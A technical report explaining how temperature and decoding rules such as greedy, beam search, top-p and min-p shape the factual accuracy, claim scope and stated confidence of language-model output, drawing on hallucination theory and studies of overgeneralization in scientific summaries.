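# How decoding settings affect the accuracy, scope and stated confidence of language-model text

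## How decoding turns a model's probabilities into text

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a given text. Decoding is the procedure that uses those probabilities to choose one piece after another until the answer is complete. Developers who use a model through a programming interface can usually adjust decoding, most often with a setting called temperature. Common advice ties this setting to accuracy. For example, *Temperature*, a documentation page from the model developer Mistral AI, recommends very low values for mathematics, classification and healthcare, and higher ones for brainstorming and fiction.

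The advice may be right, since a low temperature could suppress an improbable word that would lead to an invented detail. But it could also favour stock phrasings, which tend to leave out the limits of a claim, such as "in adults over 65" or "after 12 weeks". The arithmetic below shows why both effects are plausible.

### From scores to probabilities

Models work in tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of very roughly 10,000 to 100,000 entries. At each step the model computes one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the temperature $T$ enters as a divisor:

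$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At $T = 1$, the distribution is the one the model learned in training.

Suppose a model's vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At $T = 1$ the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Halving the temperature to 0.5 doubles the logits to 4, 2 and 0, which gives 87%, 12% and 2% after rounding. At $T = 2$ the logits halve to 1, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities flatten to 51%, 31% and 19%.

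The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. A is $\exp(1/T)$ times as likely as B, or about 7.4 times at $T = 0.5$, 2.7 times at $T = 1$ and 1.6 times at $T = 2$. Changing the temperature never changes the order of the tokens. Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that every token, including C, keeps some chance at any temperature above zero. The formula would divide by zero at $T = 0$, so software usually takes the top token instead.

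Real distributions are messier, partly because tokens are not always whole words. Mistral AI shows the most likely tokens when its 7-billion-parameter model is asked to name the best mythical creature in one word. "Dragon" comes first, "Un" (presumably the start of "Unicorn") second, and "Drag", another way to begin "Dragon", third. At $T = 0$ the answer is always "Dragon", but at $T = 0.2$ decoding can already select "Un". Once decoding has picked a token, the program appends it to the text and the model computes new logits for the longer text, so an early choice affects the probabilities of all later tokens.

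### The decoding rules

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. In the example, it takes A first at any temperature. But taking the most probable token at each step doesn't always produce the most probable text. Suppose the most probable token after A has a probability of 30%, and the most probable token after B has a probability of 90%. The most probable two-token text beginning with A then has a probability of about 20% (0.67 × 0.30), and the most probable one beginning with B has a probability of about 22% (0.24 × 0.90). Greedy decoding produces the less probable of the two because it takes A first.

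Beam search looks further ahead by keeping a fixed number of partial texts (the beam width), extending each and retaining the most probable results. With a width of 2, it keeps both A and B after the first step and so finds the better text at the second. It may still miss the most probable text overall. In *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) consider it well suited to translation and summarization, where output length is fairly predictable, and less suited to dialogue or stories.

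Sampling draws the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Most sampling rules first cut away part of the list and rescale what remains to 100%:

- Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. With k = 2 it keeps A and B, at 73% and 27%.
- Top-p or nucleus sampling, which Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9 it keeps A and B, which together hold 91%.
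- Min-p sampling, from Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. They recommend a fraction between 0.05 and 0.1. With 0.1 the bar stands at 6.7%, so all three tokens survive.

Temperature conventionally comes first and the cut second, which means that the same cut keeps different tokens at different temperatures:

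| Rule | T = 0.5 (87/12/2%) | T = 1 (67/24/9%) | T = 2 (51/31/19%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | A | A | A |
| Top-k, k = 2 | A, B | A, B | A, B |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | A, B | A, B | A, B, C |
| Min-p, 0.1 | A, B | A, B, C | A, B, C |

The choice of truncation rule matters most at high temperatures. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a sentence about rainbows that breaks off after "dispersion of". The model gives "light" a probability of 98.3% at $T = 1$ and 34.4% at $T = 3$. At $T = 3$, top-p still allows "water" and "moisture", while min-p leaves only "light" (80.9%) and "sunlight" (19.1%). A result reported for "temperature 1.5" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which truncation rule was used.

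### What training has settled beforehand

Decoding can only select from the probability distribution produced by training, which has several stages. A base model has learned only to predict text. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a narrower set of data. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. Preference training uses judgements of which response is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one form, which rewards responses of the kind people preferred. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is another, which adjusts the model's probabilities directly on pairs of better and worse responses.

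Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, document one such pipeline in full. Their base models were first trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The "Think" versions then went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning rewards for outputs that can be checked. Not all models follow this sequence. Among the open models in *Represented but misread* (2026), Apertus 1.5 has its reinforcement learning before DPO, and one Olmo 3 variant skips supervised fine-tuning. Each stage changes the logits, so a temperature of 0.7 can have quite different effects on a base model and the chat model built on it.

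### Three parts of epistemic fidelity

This report uses the term "epistemic fidelity" because "accuracy" is too loose. The term covers whether text is true about the world, whether it is faithful to a source, and whether its confidence matches the model's own uncertainty.

A model's answer can be true without being faithful to its source, and the reverse. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each. In the first, a document states that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars, and a model that must answer from the document replies "Paris", which is true but unfaithful to the document. In the second, a model whose training data end in September 2023 names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Games. That answer is faithful to the training data and was true when the data ended, but it was false a year later. Changing the decoding rule can't correct it, because the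 model never saw the newer fact.

In summaries, additions that the source does not support are usually false, at least in older systems. For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez, Narayan and colleagues asked trained annotators to check one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. More than 70% of the summaries contained something that the article did not support, and over 90% of the material from outside the article was wrong.

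A faithful summary preserves the scope of its source's claims, meaning the population, period, conditions and strength of evidence to which they are limited. A summary overgeneralizes when it states a claim more broadly than its source does. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, look for three signs of this. The first is a generic, which is a claim about a whole category with no quantifier, such as "statins reduce strokes". The second is a shift from the past tense ("reduced") to the present ("reduces"), which extends a finding beyond the people studied. The third is a recommendation where the source only described a result.

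An invented trial makes the difference concrete. Say that 240 adults over 65 with mild hypertension took either a placebo or a fictional drug, velatrin, for 12 weeks, and that systolic blood pressure fell by 6 mmHg more on the drug. Three summaries:

- Faithful: "Over 12 weeks, velatrin lowered systolic pressure by 6 mmHg more than placebo in 240 adults over 65 with mild hypertension."
- Overgeneralized: "Velatrin lowers blood pressure."
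- Embellished: "At 14 Spanish hospitals, velatrin lowered systolic pressure by 6 mmHg more than placebo over 12 weeks in 240 adults over 65 with mild hypertension."

The embellished sentence keeps every limit on the claim but adds an unsupported detail. The overgeneralized sentence adds no details, so a check for unsupported names and numbers would pass it, even though a 30-year-old reader might think it applies to them.

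The remaining part of fidelity is confidence, which can be judged by two standards. One is calibration, which means that confidence matches accuracy, so answers given 70% confidence should be right about 70% of the time. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, use the other standard, which compares the wording of an answer with the model's own distribution. They sample many answers to one question and treat the share that do not contradict a given claim as the model's confidence in it. If only half of the samples are compatible with a particular film director, the confidence is about 0.5, so "possibly" would fit, but an unhedged "she directed it" sounds far too sure.

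Decoding interferes with this measurement. Greedy decoding would return the same director every time, hiding the disagreement even though the model's probabilities had not changed. Eikema and colleagues therefore sample from the unaltered distribution.

### Two hypotheses and a third possibility

The common-phrasing hypothesis holds that low temperature makes text less faithful. A bare claim ("the drug lowers blood pressure") recurs across many texts, while its qualifiers vary between studies, so the model may assign the most probability to the claim without qualifiers. Lowering the temperature would then raise that probability further. If the hypothesis is right, lower temperatures should produce more overgeneralization and more certain wording.

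Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, make a closely related argument about facts. In their example, a model writing a biography of a historical figure who was a lawyer picks "doctor" because it is the more likely word, then writes the rest of the biography to fit. Their survey offers no new test of this. Holtzman and colleagues observed that the highest-scoring long texts are "often generic, repetitive, and awkward", but by "generic" they mean bland, which doesn't by itself show that the texts leave out qualifiers.

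The unlikely-token hypothesis is the opposite. A made-up hospital, date or dosage could be any of thousands of tokens, each improbable, but their combined probability is substantial. Holtzman and colleagues call this region the "unreliable tail" of the distribution. Aboulalaâ gives the example of a tail with 3% of the probability at each step. Over 500 tokens, the model will almost certainly draw from the tail at least once, and it then continues from that token as if it belonged there. If the hypothesis is right, lowering the temperature should reduce embellishment. Scope should stay the same or improve, because the text departs from its source less often.

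In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) proved that cutting the tail, by discarding tokens below a probability threshold, can guarantee that every remaining token has a nonzero true probability. This means each remaining token is possible as language, which is a much weaker property than being correct. An invented detail can also be a likely token. A model that must supply a year will rank some year first, and greedy decoding will output that year whether or not it is correct.

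The two hypotheses concern different errors, so both can hold at once. In the earlier example with logits 2, 1 and 0, A could open the overgeneralized sentence about velatrin, B the faithful one and C the embellished one. Lowering the temperature from $T = 1$ to $T = 0.5$ would then cut the embellished opening from 9% to 2%, as the unlikely-token hypothesis predicts, but it would also raise the overgeneralized opening from 67% to 87% and cut the faithful one from 24% to 12%. If A and B were swapped, so that the faithful sentence ranked first, the same change would make both errors rarer. The effect on overgeneralization therefore depends on which phrasing the model ranks first, and only measurement can settle that. Peters and Chin-Yee advise a temperature of 0 for high-stakes summaries to guard against overgeneralization, which is the opposite of what the common-phrasing hypothesis would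 imply.

Temperature can also have little effect. With logits of 10, 1 and 0 in place of 2, 1 and 0, A has more than 98% of the probability at every temperature from 0.5 to 2. Fine-tuned models often have similarly few plausible next tokens, according to *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025). If the most probable token is wrong in such a case, changing the temperature will rarely fix the error. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) repeatedly sampled new answers to questions that models had answered confidently but wrongly. At $T = 0.7$, a Mistral model gave the same wrong answer 68.4% of the time and a Qwen model 72.3%, and fewer than 7.1% of the new samples contained the right answer. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), which deals with industrial uses, concludes that low temperature reduces variation between runs but cannot prevent errors that come from what the model has stored.

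Other early evidence for a small effect is weaker than it looks. *Grounded Optimization* (2026) had GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, rewrite personal documents without safeguards. The average number of detected errors fell from 2.48 at $T = 0$ to 1.80 at $T = 1$, whereas the unlikely-token hypothesis predicts a rise, but the standard deviations were larger than the averages. Li, Sleem and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature on Large Language Models*, tested 12 models at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.9. Summarization scores varied by at most about 4% in the large models and by as much as 154% in the small ones. However, the score counts word sequences shared with a reference summary, so omitting a qualifier such as "in adults over 65" would barely change it.

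## What probability theory predicts about greedy and low-temperature decoding

Decoding rules compare tokens rather than the meanings readers care about. A model can express one meaning in many ways, and the probability of that meaning is divided among the different wordings. Low temperatures favour the largest individual shares, which can remove either invented details or qualifiers, depending on how the probability is split.

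### One meaning, many wordings

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes how strings with the same meaning compete for probability. One example is a multiple-choice question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The right option is "whirlpool bath", but a language model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", which is just as correct but isn't one of the options. That can leave "whirlpool bath" with less probability than the wrong option "puddle". Similarly, GPT-3 (an OpenAI model from 2020) ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but "Canada" above "U.S. of A.".

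Holtzman and colleagues were worried about ranking fixed options. They saw less of a problem for free text, because a sampled answer is probably valid as long as valid strings together hold most of the probability. But that reasoning only works at $T = 1$. Dividing the logits by $T$ raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 100%, so $T = 0.5$ squares the probabilities before rescaling, which shrinks small ones proportionally much more than large ones.

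For the invented drug velatrin, suppose three opening tokens lead to a properly qualified claim ("Over" at 25%, "In" at 20% and "Among" at 15%) and one leads to the bare generic ("Velatrin" at 40%). At $T = 1$, the summary is faithful 60% of the time. At $T = 0.5$, the probabilities are squared and rescaled to sum to 1. The squares are 0.0625, 0.04, 0.0225 and 0.16, which add up to 0.285, so the generic's share grows to 0.16/0.285, or 56%. Greedy decoding produces the generic every time. The common-phrasing hypothesis therefore requires only that no single qualified wording is more probable than the generic, even if the qualified wordings are more probable in total.

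Now suppose the faithful summary has only one opening, with a probability of 70%, and three other openings, at 10% each, lead to different invented details. The same squaring reduces the probability of an invented detail from 30% to about 6%, and greedy decoding reduces it to zero.

| Error | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic (40%, against 25, 20 and 15%) | 32% | 40% | 56% | 100% |
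| Embellishment (three at 10%, against 70%) | 53% | 30% | 6% | 0% |

The invented details lose here for the same reason that the qualified claims lost before: several wordings share their probability. If a meaning has total probability $P$ and $n$ equally likely wordings, its weight before rescaling is

$$n \left(\frac{P}{n}\right)^{1/T}$$

which is $P^2/n$ at $T = 0.5$. Doubling the number of wordings halves the weight. Invented hospitals come in thousands of variants, which favours the unlikely-token hypothesis, but there may also be a great many ways to state the limits of a trial.

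Greedy decoding produces the meaning that has the single most probable wording. As the temperature drops from $T = 1$ towards greedy decoding, that meaning's share of the probability can fall before it rises. Suppose one meaning has one wording at 30% and thirty at 1% each, while a rival has two wordings at 20% each. The first meaning's share falls from 60% at $T = 1$ to 54% at $T = 0.5$, then rises to 100% under greedy decoding. An experiment that compares $T = 1$ with $T = 0.5$ could therefore find the opposite effect from one that compares $T = 1$ with greedy decoding, even if both are correct.

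*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a check for whether this kind of competition can matter. If all the other strings together have less probability than the gap between the two leading options, regrouping synonyms can't change the winner. In the first velatrin case, the other openings total 35%, which is more than the 15-point gap (40 against 25), so regrouping can change the winner. In the second, they total 20%, which is less than the 60-point gap, so it can't.

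It is less clear how often competition decides the outcome in practice. Holtzman and colleagues tried to correct for this competition by dividing each option's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral phrase such as "the answer is". With the largest GPT-3, this raised accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% on everyday-knowledge questions (CommonsenseQA) and from 33.2% to 58.0% on science questions (OpenBookQA), but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on another science set, ARC-Easy. None of these tests involved qualifiers. Only a comparison of summaries of the same source at different temperatures can show which of the two velatrin cases is typical.

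### Where the wordings diverge

In both velatrin cases, every wording starts with a different token, but real wordings often share an opening. Suppose the four texts of the first case keep their probabilities, but all three qualified ones begin with "In" ("In adults over 65", "In a 12-week trial", "In 240 patients"). The first choice is then between "In" at 60% and "Velatrin" at 40%. At $T = 0.5$ the generic text's share falls to 31%, and greedy decoding never produces it. This reverses the first case's prediction, although only the point at which the texts diverge has changed.

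This happens because temperature works on one token at a time. Raising the probabilities of whole texts to a power is a different operation, although Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, note that people commonly confuse the two. Their proof compares the weights that a candidate token receives. With $p(x)$ for the probability of each complete text $x$ that starts with the candidate, the weights are

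$$w_{\text{token}} = \Big(\sum_x p(x)\Big)^{1/T} \qquad w_{\text{text}} = \sum_x p(x)^{1/T}$$

Token-level temperature sums the probabilities of a token's possible continuations, then raises the total to a power. Whole-text sharpening raises each text's probability to that power before summing, which gives less weight to a token whose probability is spread over many continuations.

Suppose opening A has a probability of 55% and leads to ten equally likely texts, while opening B has a probability of 45% and leads to one. Sampling at $T = 0.5$ squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. Done token by token, this picks B 40% of the time (0.2025/0.505). Done on whole texts, it would pick B 87% of the time, because the ten A texts, at 5.5% each, have squares that add up to only 0.03. Greedy decoding picks A and ends with a 5.5% text, even though the B text has a probability of 45%.

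*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes a short proof that the difference comes from rescaling. Token-level temperature rescales the probabilities at every step. After A, each of the ten continuations has a probability of 10%, so their squares add up to 0.1. Rescaling the squares to add up to 1 multiplies each by ten, which cancels the penalty for splitting probability among many continuations. Whole-text sharpening keeps the penalty because it rescales only once, over all texts.

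Neither lowering the token-level temperature nor raising whole-text probabilities to a power is always better. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) illustrates a weakness of low temperature with a model that has to work out 2 + 2. The model starts by guessing 60% of the time and by planning 40% of the time. At $T = 0.25$ it guesses about 84% of the time, although planning is more likely to lead to the right answer. For scope, token-level temperature can do better. In the version of the velatrin example where the qualified texts share "In", squaring whole-text probabilities still gives the generic text 56%, compared with 31% for token-level temperature.

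The common-phrasing hypothesis should therefore hold more strongly for methods that favour probable whole texts than for low temperature itself. Beam search tends to favour such texts, and preference training may too, since it acts on whole responses. Exact whole-text sharpening is infeasible because it would require a sum over every possible text. Karan and Du approximate it by repeatedly rewriting a draft from a random point onwards and accepting or rejecting the new version according to its probability.

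### When the most probable text is empty

If more probable texts were better texts, a search that always found the most probable one would beat greedy decoding. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, ran such a search in machine translation. Each extra token lowers a text's probability, so their program could discard any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one found so far, and find the most probable translation without listing them all. They used a standard translation model to translate 2,169 English sentences into German. The BLEU scores in the table measure overlap with a human translation.

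| Method | BLEU | Length relative to human translation | Missed the most probable text | Empty output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

Stahlberg and Byrne found that the most probable translation was empty for more than half of the sentences they tested, and for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens. This can happen because a translation's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token of a good 40-token translation has a probability of 80%, the whole translation has a probability of $0.8^{40}$, or about 0.013%. With a 0.1% probability of stopping before the first word, the empty translation is more than seven times as probable as the good one.

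Banning very short outputs didn't solve the problem. When outputs had to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence, many of the most probable translations were still only 30% to 50% as long. But when the search had to match the length of the human translation, it scored slightly better than beam search (37.9 against 37.0, on about half of the test set). Most of the loss in quality seems to come from the high probability the model gives to short translations.

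Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argue that the search for the most probable text is more at fault than the model. They sampled 1,000 translations per sentence from models that translate German, Nepali and Sinhala to and from English. The empty translation appeared for 3% to 33% of sentences, depending on the language pair and test set, and for those sentences it made up only about one of the 1,000 samples. The samples were about as long as human translations, whereas beam search usually produced shorter translations whose word statistics differed more from those of the training data.

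Eikema and Aziz call the most probable translation "essentially arbitrary" because it holds so little of the total probability. *Making the Most of your Model*, a 2024 thesis, also describes it as often a poor choice but explores other causes. Its low probability can't be the whole explanation, since every other translation is even less probable.

Random sampling alone does not solve this problem. On text from the test sets, single samples averaged 22.4 on METEOR, another measure of overlap with human translations, while beam search scored 28.6. Minimum Bayes risk decoding scored 28.8, about the same as beam search. It draws several samples, 30 in this case, and returns the one that is most similar on average to the others. Eikema and Aziz point out that choosing the most probable text is the special case in which only an exact match counts as similar. With a similarity measure that treated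 the three qualified velatrin wordings as equivalent, the method would combine their 60% probability and choose one of them over the generic wording.

The bias toward brevity in translation also applies to qualifiers at the end of a sentence. Suppose that after "Velatrin lowers blood pressure" the model gives 30% probability to a full stop and 70% to "in", and that "in" leads to many different qualifiers, none with more than 20% of the total probability. The most probable sentence is then the one without a qualifier, but greedy decoding picks "in" and writes one. This fits the translation results, in which greedy output was slightly longer than the human translations. The findings on empty output apply mainly to thorough searches for the most probable text, and much less to greedy decoding. They also come from small specialized models. In long open-ended text, the typical failure is a repetition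 loop instead.

### How rare errors accumulate

The case for a low temperature is strongest in long texts. If every token has a probability $\varepsilon$ of being a bad one, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one bad token in $n$ steps is

$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^n$$

If a bad token has a 1% chance of being sampled at each of 100 steps, the chance of sampling at least one is 63%. If the only alternative at each step is one good token at 99%, lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts the bad token's probability to about 0.01% per step, and the chance of sampling at least one in 100 steps to 1%. The benefit is smaller if several good tokens share the probability. With ten good tokens at 9.9% each, the bad token still has a probability of about 0.1% per step, or 10% over 100 steps.

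Treating errors as independent is a simplification, because the risk at each step depends on what came before. The risk is close to zero in the middle of a stock phrase and much higher at a name, date or dosage. Errors can also cluster. If bad tokens always came in runs of ten, the same average rate would put ten errors in about one 100-token text in ten and none in the rest.

Clusters of errors are plausible because a model computes each token from the text so far, including its own mistakes. For *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang, Press and colleagues wrote three sets of questions to test this. ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with another false claim. In separate tests, ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 could identify 87%. The researchers concluded that the models over-commit to an early error and then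 make others they would otherwise have avoided.

Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, tested this explanation more rigorously. They took 111 wrong answers from three instruction-tuned models, replaced the first wrong fact with the correct one and let the model rewrite the rest. The share of answers with a later error dropped from 92.5% to 48.1%, but substituting a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much. When the models had to supply only the fact itself, they got it right in just 2 of the 111 cases. Early errors therefore affect what follows, but on obscure questions like these the model usually had no better answer for the error to displace.

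In another experiment, Sadi and colleagues planted false statements in short texts and used greedy decoding to answer questions about them. Every Transformer model (the usual design for language models) with 410 million or more parameters repeated the planted falsehood in at least 94.6% of the cases with longer texts, even for facts it otherwise had right. The prompt included an instruction to answer only from the text, so the result partly measures instruction-following. It still shows that a false statement in the context can become the most probable continuation.

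Lamba and colleagues list greedy and beam search among the causes of hallucination, partly because early errors carry forward, but this can happen at any temperature. A low temperature only makes the rest of the text more predictable given its beginning, whether or not that beginning is right.

### Why calibrated models produce some falsehoods

Language models invent some facts because they have learned their training data well. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves a lower limit on how often certain models generate false statements, even if every statement in their training data is true. The result concerns facts that no rule can predict, such as where a particular person ate a tuna sandwich last Tuesday.

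Here, a model is "calibrated" if the claims it generates with a given probability have, on average, that same frequency in real text. This definition compares the model with the language it learned from and does not depend on whether an answer contains words like "probably".

The proof uses an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of facts that occur exactly once in a sample indicates how much of the language is about facts that the sample missed. If half of the sandwich reports in the training data are one-offs, then about half of all future reports will be new. A calibrated model has to leave roughly that much probability for claims it has never seen. It has no means of telling which of them are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that probability lands on falsehoods. In the simplest version, with at least 99% probability over training sets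 of $n$ documents:

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \text{share seen once} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300 \times \text{facts}}{\text{possible falsehoods}} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The last two terms are small when the training set is large and the facts have very many false alternatives. The proof also assumes that each document contains at most one fact, that there is no prompt, and that all unseen claims are about equally likely to be true.

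The theorem doesn't make every kind of error inevitable. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to make errors in arithmetic or in facts that recur in the training data. Those facts probably include the titles of most books and articles. Kalai and Vempala also see no statistical reason for a model to misstate a source document, because a summary can be checked against its source. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an embellished summary of the velatrin trial.

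The bound depends on how well calibrated the model's output is as sampled. A low temperature makes that output miscalibrated, which weakens the bound. If the prompt leaves the subject open, the model would then keep to its most probable statements, many of which presumably appeared often in its training data. Its output would contain fewer falsehoods and vary much less.

A model answering a question does not have that freedom. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to models that receive prompts and can answer "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The paper also derives a more general bound. When the model's probabilities are used to sort statements into valid and invalid, the error rate of its generated text is at least roughly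 twice the error rate of the sorting. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, so it causes few errors, but no pattern lets a model work out a birthday missing from the training data.

The effect of decoding on such a question again depends on where the wordings diverge. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, to give Adam Kalai's birthday as day and month, but only if known. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

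A model asked for someone's birthday might give "I don't know" a probability of 10% and spread the other 90% evenly over 365 dates, at about 0.25% each. Squaring and renormalizing the probabilities of whole answers would raise "I don't know" to 82%. Token-by-token decoding can lower it instead. If each digit is a token and the day is written first, all dates from the 10th to the 19th of any month share the first token "1", which therefore has a probability of about 30%. Greedy decoding then starts with "1" and invents a birthday, and sampling at $T = 0.5$ lowers the probability of "I don't know" from 10% to 4%. If two digits form one token, each day of the month has a probability of only about 3%, so greedy decoding returns "I don't know".

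Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A system that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated by their definition.

### What the most likely answer leaves out

Further training could in principle teach a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because most tests reward it. If a correct answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while an abstention scores zero. Nine of the ten benchmarks they examined use this kind of grading.

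The same scoring rule favours greedy decoding. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, and these match their chances of being correct. Always giving the first answer scores 40%. Sampling scores 34% ($0.4^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.3^2$), and no other strategy beats 40%. This assumes each answer has only one wording. Otherwise, surface form competition can put the wrong answer first. Even when the assumption holds, the reader sees the same answer whether its probability was 40% or 95%.

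The missing probability matters when errors are penalized. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for an error. At $t = 0.75$ an error loses three points, so the model should say "I don't know" instead of giving the 40% answer. A reader can't tell this from greedy output alone, because it doesn't show the answer's probability.

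Repeated sampling can recover some of the lost information. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered each of 4,326 factual questions twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers were consistent, and abstained if they weren't. All four models gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer correct ones, so the change would have hurt them in a ranking by accuracy. With greedy decoding, the two answers would almost always match, so the check would catch very few errors.

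Sampling doesn't help much when the most probable token is wrong, because no temperature changes the ranking of the tokens by probability. If the wrong token has a probability of 60% and the right one 40%, the right one's probability becomes 31% at $T = 0.5$ and 45% at $T = 2$. It approaches 50% as the temperature rises but never reaches it, and in a real vocabulary thousands of other wrong tokens would also gain probability. In a longer answer, greedy decoding may happen to miss a wrong text that is the most probable overall, as it missed the 45% text after opening B. It can miss a correct text in the same way.

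*HACK* (2025) looked for such persistent errors in Mistral models by sampling answers to the same question and measuring how much their meanings varied. Some hallucinations showed little variation at $T = 1$, and a larger number did at $T = 0.5$. The increase is expected, since lowering the temperature makes samples more alike. The cases at $T = 1$ are more informative because sampling from the models' unaltered probabilities still rarely produced a different answer.

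## Experiments on scope and added detail in summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee provide the most direct evidence on whether a low temperature broadens the claims in a summary. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts and found that broad claims were much rarer at $T = 0$ than at $T = 0.7$. This counts against the common-phrasing hypothesis, but some of the difference may come from the choice of models.

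### How the study measured scope

Peters and Chin-Yee took the 25 most recent research abstracts, as of December 2023, from each of eight journals. Four were medical journals, including *The Lancet* and the *BMJ*, and four multidisciplinary, including *Nature* and *Science*. The models wrote 4,300 summaries of these 200 abstracts and 600 summaries of 100 full-length medical articles.

A text counted as "generalized" if any of its claims about results was a generic, used the present tense or recommended an action. Otherwise it counted as "restricted". Two experts labelled the texts, and a third researcher, who didn't know where each text came from, labelled 100 of them independently. Agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.95 on the kappa scale, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, so the labels are reliable.

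In practice, the overgeneralization label mostly corresponds to tense. Generics are in the present tense by definition, and recommendations usually are too. For the four older models, the number of summaries that introduced a broad claim equals the number that switched from past to present, under every prompt. One abstract reported that, among adults with obesity, bariatric surgery "was associated" with less cancer than no surgery. DeepSeek's summary changed this to "is associated", and the study lists it as an overgeneralization even though it still mentioned adults with obesity and the comparison with nonsurgical care.

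Other summaries lost much more. The table compares an abstract's conclusion about dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, with a sentence from a summary by LLaMA 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta:

| | Original abstract | Summary sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | "was superior to placebo in improving glycaemic control" | "is an effective and safe treatment option for improving glycaemic control" |
| Patients | Youths with type 2 diabetes, with or without metformin or basal insulin | Youths with type 2 diabetes |
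| Dose | 0.75 or 1.5 mg once a week | Missing |
| Period | 26 weeks | Missing |
| Body mass index | No effect | Missing |

This summary and the one about bariatric surgery get the same two-way label. The label also leaves little room for an increase in the multidisciplinary journals, where 88 of the 100 original abstracts were already generalized, compared with 20 of the 100 medical ones. When GPT-4 Turbo was simply asked for a summary, the count rose from 20 to 50 for the medical abstracts but only from 88 to 91 for the multidisciplinary ones. The medical abstracts are therefore more informative, and the six newer models summarized only those.

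### Differences between models and prompts

Peters and Chin-Yee used three prompts: a request for a summary, the same request with an instruction to take a deep breath and work step by step, and a request with an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies. The table shows how many of the 100 medical summaries were generalized. The models marked with an asterisk ran at $T = 0.7$ through an API, and the others ran through their public websites at undisclosed settings.

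| Source of text | Plain prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | | |
| Claude 2* | 19 | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo* | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | | |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | | |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo* | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B* | 51 | | |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B* | 89 | 76 | 93 |

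The models differed greatly, and newer ones were often worse. Most errors introduced broad claims rather than removing them. With the plain prompt, LLaMA 3.3 introduced a broad claim in 71 summaries of restricted abstracts and removed one in only 2 cases. Claude 2's errors were nearly balanced over all 200 abstracts, with broad claims introduced in 10 cases and removed in 13.

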